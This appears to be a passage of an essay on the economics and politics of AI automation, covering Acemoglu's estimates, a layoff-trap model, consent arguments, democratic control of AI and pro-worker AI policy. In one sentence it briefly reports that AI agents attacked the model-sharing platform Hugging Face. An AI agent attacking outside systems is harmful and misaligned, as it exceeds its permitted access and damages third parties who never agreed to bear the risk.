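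For automation, Acemoglu estimates only the harm that arises because displaced workers lose rents, the part of their pay above what they could earn elsewhere. He used patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015 to see how far innovation shifted towards automation as populations aged and manual workers became scarcer. The results also indicate how much past work in a field makes further work there easier, an effect that can make a small initial bias grow. If the lost rents are worth 15 percent of workers' pay, the best ratio of automation to other innovation is 18 percent below the one the market produces, and the distortion costs society about 1 percent of consumption. If the rents are half as large, the figures are 9 percent and 0.2 percent. Acemoglu calls the estimates suggestive and asks readers to treat them with "ample caution".

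Acemoglu leaves research fashions out of the calculation. He concedes that it is hard to judge objectively whether researchers' enthusiasm for a subject is a "fad", and he lists as an open question whether AI researchers are biased towards automation. This is a significant concession, given how much weight he and Johnson put on innovators' vision elsewhere. The part of the argument he can measure does not depend on claims about vision, but the resulting loss is fairly small.

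### Competing firms and lost customers

In the argument so far, automation is excessive only when a machine costs more than the worker's time is worth. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a different problem, which can arise even when machines are highly productive. It adapts the task model to an industry whose workers are also its customers.

Under their illustrative numbers, AI that replaces the $20 worker costs 30 percent of the wage, or $6, so the firm saves $14. The worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from other sources, ends up $14 poorer, and would have spent half of that on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $7 of sales. If it has seven equal firms, the one that automates bears only $1 of that loss, and its rivals bear the other $6.

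Each further task is harder to hand over to AI. A firm keeps automating until the cost of integrating the next task reaches $13, which is its $14 saving less its own $1 of lost sales. Together the firms would do best to stop at $7, which is the $14 saving less the $7 of sales they lose between them. If integration costs rise steadily, they automate nearly twice as much as they would if they acted together, and both profits and workers' incomes are lower. No firm can fix this by holding back, since its rivals' layoffs would still hurt it. A monopolist would bear all $7 of the lost sales, so it would stop at $7.

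Cheaper AI doesn't close the gap between where firms stop automating and where they should stop, because it raises both points by the same amount. AI that produces more per task widens the gap, because each firm automates further to take customers from the others, and none gains any when they all do it. Lower prices let people buy more, however, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not claim that better AI makes society poorer overall.

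The result depends on displaced workers not regaining their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would imply too little automation. The model also covers a single industry, and in its basic version the owners spend none of their profits there. If they spend some there, the gap narrows and sometimes closes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, since layoffs in one would reduce sales in all of them. But owners' extra profits would also pay for goods and investment in other industries, and the model doesn't show which effect is larger. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs on the necessary scale have not yet happened, so for now their result is a warning about what competition could do.

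### Present AI

Cowen thinks the worry is exaggerated. On Conversations with Tyler, he told Acemoglu that the American labour share, once adjusted for pay in company stock, has fallen only from 62 to 60 percent. He also cited a new study of France up to 2019 that found no effect of automation on the labour share. Acemoglu did not know the study, but replied that the evidence from firms and industries is very clear, and that 20 or 30 papers besides his own find that automation reduces the labour share. National figures are harder to interpret because they also reflect which firms and industries are growing.

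Both men can be right, and neither figure shows whether automation is excessive. The $8 machine makes society richer and the $19 machine makes it poorer, though both remove the same worker from the same task. A stable labour share is good evidence that workers' position has not generally collapsed, but to find waste, researchers have to compare the savings from automation with what displaced workers go on to produce.

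Acemoglu's productivity forecasts bear more directly on whether AI is so-so. In a 2024 paper, he argued that AI would raise productivity only slightly over the next ten years. In July 2026 he told Cowen that he would now revise his estimates up "a little bit, but not radically". Models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications that ordinary firms need had developed slowly. He said AI agents might speed up that development, which would be "a game-changer". Cowen said he would be shocked if AI added less than information technology did in the late 1990s, which was half a percentage point a year. Acemoglu expects one or two years of very rapid growth before 2034, but not a transformation.

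AI could save a great deal on a few tasks, so a low forecast for the whole economy would not prove that AI is so-so. Programming seems to be one of those tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of recorded code changes by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer took the increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone took it to 180 percent.

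Much less of this reached users. Developers worked on 50 percent more projects and made 30 percent more releases of finished software. New apps multiplied in most of the four online stores the researchers checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues think this is mainly because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Their data leave out software that companies write for internal use, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly.

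The study shows that a huge saving on one task can turn into a much smaller gain in output while people remain the bottleneck. A 30 percent increase in releases is still a large gain from a tool, so the study does not make coding AI look so-so. It also does not show whether anyone lost a job. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are strong complements, which is encouraging for the people who do the reviewing, at least until AI can do that too.

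Suppose AI becomes good enough to do the $20 worker's job for $2. The firm gains $18, the worker loses $6 and society gains $12. The objection to so-so automation no longer applies to this job, and neither taxes nor worker rents make the replacement excessive. Taxes and rents still matter for tasks that AI does only slightly more cheaply than people, and they could matter more than before if AI also takes over other work the person could do. If the worker's time were worth only $5 elsewhere and the wage stayed at $20, the $8 machine would leave society $3 worse off instead of $6 better off.

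The argument about innovation also still holds, because a good machine can be worse than an alternative nobody developed. If a $2 tool let the same worker produce $40 of value an hour instead of $20, society would gain $18 rather than $12. Finding out whether inventors could have built such a tool would take evidence beyond this arithmetic. The layoff trap also remains possible as long as displaced workers do not recover their income. However cheap the machine becomes, the worker who had a $6 rent still loses it, and nobody who profits from the machine has to compensate the worker.

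## Whether voluntary adoption makes the outcome legitimate

The worker who loses that $6 never agreed to lose it. A defender of the market can reply that nobody needed the worker's agreement, because the maker owned the machine and the buyer owned the money. The consent argument then has three premises:

1. Everyone who makes, buys or works with a machine does so voluntarily.
2. A voluntary exchange wrongs nobody.
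3. If none of the exchanges wrongs anybody, their combined result is legitimate.

If fair exchanges always lead to a fair result, any amount of automation is acceptable as long as people arrive at it through free exchange. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of that premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick asks what anyone could complain about, since they all chose to pay. The argument doesn't depend on automation raising output, so showing that some automation is wasteful does not refute it. Acemoglu and Johnson do not set the argument out this way, but their work offers material against each of its premises.

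### Choosing from what developers have built

The depot owner can only buy equipment that somebody has designed. If engineers have produced five packing lines and no testing equipment, buying a line shows only that the owner prefers it to packing by hand, not that the owner, the packers or the customers would have preferred it to testing equipment. The packers have even less choice, since they can work beside the line or leave.

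Nozick thought that other people's decisions can leave you with poor options without making your choice involuntary, provided they had a right to decide as they did. In his example, people pair off in marriage until the last two can only marry each other or stay single, yet nobody has forced them into either. Engineers likewise have no duty to design testing equipment, and Nozick seems right that nobody has coerced the packers. But when people have only poor options, what they adopt is poor evidence of what they want from technology, particularly if wealthy and well-connected people had the most influence over what got built.

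Taxes pose a harder problem for the consent argument. Governments collect them by compulsion, so an owner who automates because labour is taxed more heavily than capital is not responding to free exchange alone. By the argument's own standard, that part of automation is not legitimate. A consistent libertarian would agree and call for lower taxes on labour.

AI developers choose how their products behave as well as what they are for. Joshua Gans, an economist who disagrees with Acemoglu about much of AI policy, accepts this. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he notes that a person always chooses a machine-learning system's goal, and that the people who rate its answers during training impose their own judgment on it. He says users mostly don't mind, but sometimes they may not notice. Users can change products later, though not always easily. Panellists at an MIT Sloan event warned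 that an AI system's design choices become much harder to redirect once many people have adopted it. Early adopters therefore narrow the options of everyone who comes after them.

### People outside the exchange

In *Too Much Data* (2022), Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asu Ozdaglar describe a market in which every sale is voluntary and the result is still bad. Suppose what an online platform can learn about Anna is worth $1 to it, and the same is true for Ben. Anna values her privacy at 50 cents, and Ben values his at $3. Their habits are so alike that data about one reveals almost everything about the other.

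If Ben were the only person on the platform, he would never sell his data. But Anna is willing to sell hers, and once she does, the platform knows nearly everything about him. Withholding his own data would then protect almost nothing, so he sells it for a few cents. His sale also exposes Anna, so she can't get 50 cents for hers. The platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing and gains $2, while Anna and Ben lose privacy worth $3.50.

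Ben really did consent, but only because refusing would have been useless. In the model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest a mediator that would remove what each person's data reveals about other people before passing the data on.

Something similar can happen when developers train AI on people's work. If most translators license their translations, a developer can build a system that competes with the translator who refused, and her refusal gains her little. But she loses customers rather than privacy. Hardly anyone thinks a baker needs a rival's consent to open a shop next door, even though the rival loses customers. Economists call this kind of loss a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works through prices. In a well-functioning market, customers gain at least as much as the rival loses.

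Job losses therefore don't show by themselves that a voluntary exchange has wronged somebody. Worker rents and taxes can make such losses wasteful, as they do with the $19 machine, but a loss can be wasteful without wronging anyone. A defender of the consent argument who condemns factory smoke but permits competition must also explain what people have a right to, and can't do so by pointing out that two other people made a voluntary exchange. People who think long-serving workers have some claim to their jobs will reject the premise that voluntary exchange wrongs nobody, while those who think such workers have a claim only to their agreed wages and notice will accept it.

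### Collective traps

Sometimes the people harmed are the same people who consented. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They used real payments to find out how much money students would need to deactivate a social media account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They also asked how students valued deactivating both their own accounts and those of other students at their university.

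| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

Someone who quits the apps alone misses what friends are sharing, but misses much less if the friends quit too. A researcher who looked only at the first row would conclude that the apps were making students much better off, but the second row shows that the average user would have paid to be rid of them.

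This is a strong objection to the premise that fair exchanges must add up to a legitimate result. Each student chose to stay given what the others were doing, but nobody asked them to choose between everyone staying and everyone leaving. The averages don't show how much users differed, though. Roughly two-thirds of TikTok users and half of Instagram users would have been better off without the app, but the rest would not, so many people in the supposed trap were happy to be there.

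AI can create the same kind of pressure at work. An illustrator may start using an image generator because rivals who use one charge less, and may still wish that none of them had started. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes firms in a similar position. But automation usually benefits people outside the group that feels trapped. Every illustrator might pay to keep image generators out of the trade, as every member of a cartel would pay to stop price-cutting, but their customers would pay to keep the generators. A fair version of the experiment for AI would have to include the customers, because without them it would show only that workers dislike competition.

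### Nondomination and democratic voice

The consent argument relies on a view of freedom as noninterference, in which a person is free if nobody uses force or threats to stop them. On Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu said this is not enough, because people also need opportunities and protection from others with much greater power. He calls this nondomination, an idea that goes back to the Roman Republic. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive it in the 1990s, illustrates it with a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time.

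The idea can also be applied to employment, though employment is a far milder case. A worker who earns $20 an hour and could get only $14 elsewhere stands to lose $6 an hour if the employer is displeased. The employer can use this to impose new software or closer monitoring, and the worker will consent. A worker with an equally good offer elsewhere can refuse, so consent counts for more when people have good alternatives.

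Acemoglu's example is social media. He wants no limits on what individuals may say, but he would regulate how companies use algorithms to find and exploit each person's weaknesses. He would be content with feeds that show posts from friends and chosen outlets in chronological order. Cowen objected that the printing press spread the ideas of Marx and Lenin, with far worse consequences. Acemoglu replied that societies had adjusted to books long ago, and that he might change his mind about algorithms if people adjust to those too.

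He rejects market agreement as a substitute for politics, and he also rejects social contract theories, which justify political arrangements by what people would agree to under suitable conditions. He thinks these theories replace the work of building agreement with truths that philosophers have settled in advance. He would first guarantee some meaningful individual freedom, then let communities decide the rest by consensus.

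Values can conflict. A law that made the depot owner negotiate with the packers before installing the line would protect them from the owner's power but interfere with the owner's use of the depot. When Cowen asked how to settle such conflicts, Acemoglu said, "I wish I had a perfect answer for that. I don't." Cowen suggested comparing utilities, as the philosopher Henry Sidgwick would have done, or using cost-benefit analysis. Acemoglu answered that somebody would first have to decide how to convert everything, including externalities, into utility, and that he does not trust any fixed rulebook for doing so. He thinks society should seek agreement on a temporary one.

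Acemoglu distrusts converting different people's gains and losses into a common measure, but he and Restrepo rely on such a conversion when they add up gains and losses across people to call automation excessive. The two positions are compatible if the sums are evidence for citizens to weigh, but then the sums alone cannot prove that an outcome is illegitimate.

Acemoglu applied his view to AI in the exchange with Gans. Industry leaders say both that AI will transform everything and that experts should be in charge of it. He finds these claims hard to reconcile in a democracy. If a technology will shape a society's future, he wrote, "its direction is for democratic institutions to decide." He listed four counterarguments: politics is too polarised, most citizens do not understand AI well enough, competition will keep developers in line, and today's AI leaders are broadly trustworthy. He answered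 the first by saying that big decisions sometimes bring societies together.

In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. Lovely replies that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that nobody would. He is right that nobody voted for it, but nobody voted for the mail-order catalogue either, and there would be far fewer important inventions if each one needed a vote. Acemoglu therefore needs a reason to treat AI differently, and he cites its expected scale.

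### Experiments, regulators and majorities

Gans objects mainly to a different proposal, Acemoglu's call to confine AI systems to safe domains. Acemoglu made it after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Gans says confinement would suppress experimentation and leave any that remained in the hands of a few. If governments had taken that approach from the start, he thinks, most people would never have encountered AI and start-ups would have had no chance. He also accuses Acemoglu of inconsistency, because Acemoglu, in his 2026 book, criticises planners who apply top-down engineering to people. Gans would rather deal with harms as they appear, and he is optimistic because societies have learned to live with human beings and their distortions.

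His point about concentration is good, because strict rules about where AI may operate would favour companies large enough to satisfy them, and Acemoglu says he wants decentralisation. The comparison with people is less convincing, because a company can run thousands of copies of a flawed model at once, which could do far more damage than one badly behaved employee. Experiments with AI also put outsiders at risk, such as Hugging Face, which did not volunteer for one.

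John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, makes a more general case against regulating in advance in *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax* (2024). He argues that governments have usually regulated new technologies as experience revealed their side effects, and that regulators who act sooner don't know what they are preventing and tend to protect established firms. Nobody in 1900 could have written good traffic law for 1960, but waiting also meant that the United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Waiting is reasonable when mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. Those conditions fit many workplace uses of AI better than they fit autonomous agents with access to other people's computers.

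Gans and Cochrane argue that public control would often work badly. A legislator would have to take that argument seriously, but it doesn't show that market adoption is legitimate.

Majorities and regulators can dominate people too. *Power and Progress* relies on ordinary people steering technology together, and the blog essay *Extraordinary Machine* asks what happens when different parts of society disagree. At the depot, customers would want cheap parcels and packers would want work. People would also disagree within the working class, which Acemoglu defines as everyone who lives mainly on earnings from work. Software that lets nurses do some of a doctor's job, for example, puts the two groups in conflict. Occupational licences are a real example of the danger, because elected governments grant them and people who already hold one can use the rules to keep others out.

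Pettit answers that a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they can challenge its decisions, for instance in court. Acemoglu's guarantee of individual freedom serves a similar purpose by ruling out the worst things a majority might do, but it does not determine whether the packers or the customers should win.

Wang Yilin (2026), in *工人阶级自由主义* ("Working-Class Liberalism"), a review for the Chinese magazine *Dushu*, doubts that democratic discussion can work, because it takes time, people's understanding is limited, and the powerful have more influence over it. Wang thinks workers won their past gains through struggle and bargaining power, and calls Acemoglu's programme a new utopia. This goes too far if it means that discussion never matters, but Acemoglu and Johnson's own history gives it some support, since the handloom weavers voiced many objections but had little power to make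 anyone listen.

### Policies for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu set out his remedy in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, an essay in the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI* (July 2026), which also appeared in Chinese as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主* (2026). Microsoft AI funds the journal and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, publishes it, according to magCulture's *The Humanist Review of AI #1*. Acemoglu first wants developers to stop treating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any task, as the goal. They should build tools that complement people, such as software that predicts where pupils will struggle so that their teacher can help. He then proposes four policies:

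- equal tax rates on labour and capital
- government subsidies for projects that demonstrate pro-worker AI
- a tax on digital advertising, to weaken the dominant technology companies
- markets in which experts can create and sell high-quality data

The advertising tax has the least obvious connection to work. MIT's *Digital Ad Tax Policy Brief* (2024) recommends a high flat tax on digital advertising revenue above a low threshold, with no tax on subscriptions. Dependence on advertising rewards companies for holding people's attention by any means, and AI makes them better at it. A tax would make other business models more attractive. It would also address the collective trap without closing any app, so the students who like TikTok could keep it.

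Data markets would pay experts for what they know, but *Too Much Data* suggests the price could be very low. If one electrician's records teach a model most of what another's would, each has little reason to refuse a low offer. Sellers would probably need to bargain as a group or use something like the mediator described in the paper. At an event held by The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme in Washington, Johnson's recommendations included new markets for worker voice and for ownership of expertise and data. He also wants the government to hire people who understand AI, remove licensing barriers, and concentrate on health care and education, where it has more influence over what gets built.

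None of this requires a regulator to approve individual AI systems, which Acemoglu told Cowen he had never argued for. A regulator would struggle to make such decisions anyway. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes technologies that make workers better at their present tasks, make machines better at theirs, automate tasks, let less specialised workers do expert work, or create new tasks. Only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously good for workers. Gans, in *WTF is Pro-Worker AI*, objects that a normal person would also count tools that improve workers or spread expertise as pro-worker. The narrower definition makes economic sense. If a tool lets each packer handle twice as many parcels and customers want no more parcels than before, the depot needs half as many packers. But whether a tool is pro-worker then depends on demand, so a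 regulator can't tell just by examining it.

*The Mirage of Pro-Worker AI via Public Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues that governments have no clear basis for favouring some AI technologies unless they know what the market has mispriced. Taxes and worker rents partly answer this objection. They are a good reason to change tax rates, but a much weaker guide to which demonstration projects deserve a subsidy. AEI would rather governments spend on training, competition and safety nets. It expects higher productivity to raise wages eventually, an idea Acemoglu and Johnson call the "productivity bandwagon".

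One proposal, made in a Boston Review reply to Acemoglu, is to separate income from work for some people, support them through redistribution and help them find purpose elsewhere. According to the reply, 15 million people volunteer in the United Kingdom, about half the number of paid employees. Redistribution could compensate the worker who loses $6 an hour. It would do less to prevent domination, because people who live on transfers depend on whoever controls the budget.

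### The charge of vagueness

Critics from opposite political directions have called Acemoglu's proposals vague. On 17 August 2026 *The Economist* published "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing", which criticised his work on institutions and his AI forecasts. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) reports that the article also called his approach pessimistic and unspecific. *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, defended him but also described his proposals as "all too vague". A second review, Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), asks for a fuller account of class and of how workers would organise.

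Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reported that Acemoglu wrote on X that the article felt like "a hit piece". He asked The Economist for space to respond, and it published his reply on 21 August. *Extraordinary Machine* says he accused the magazine of serving the interests of large AI companies, and finds the reply otherwise unconvincing. He set out his policies in the journal *Nature* the same day, according to the Dhaka Courier.

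*The Economist*'s motives don't affect whether it was right. Its article also quotes an unnamed economist, in a passage Smith reprinted, who says Acemoglu uses his models to support "populist policies that have been tried before and failed". This criticism is hard to reconcile with the charge of vagueness, because a policy has to be fairly definite before anyone can say it failed.

The charge of vagueness is unfair to the tax proposals. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo published specific tax rates for labour and capital in 2020, and in 2024 Acemoglu and Johnson proposed a flat 50 percent tax on annual digital advertising revenue above $500 million. The charge is much fairer to Acemoglu's claim that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction, because he has not said which institutions, how they would choose between packers and customers, or what happens if voters prefer cheap parcels.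 He also relies first on technology companies changing their ambitions. They could build pro-worker AI without asking anyone, and workers would again be choosing among options that others had built for them.
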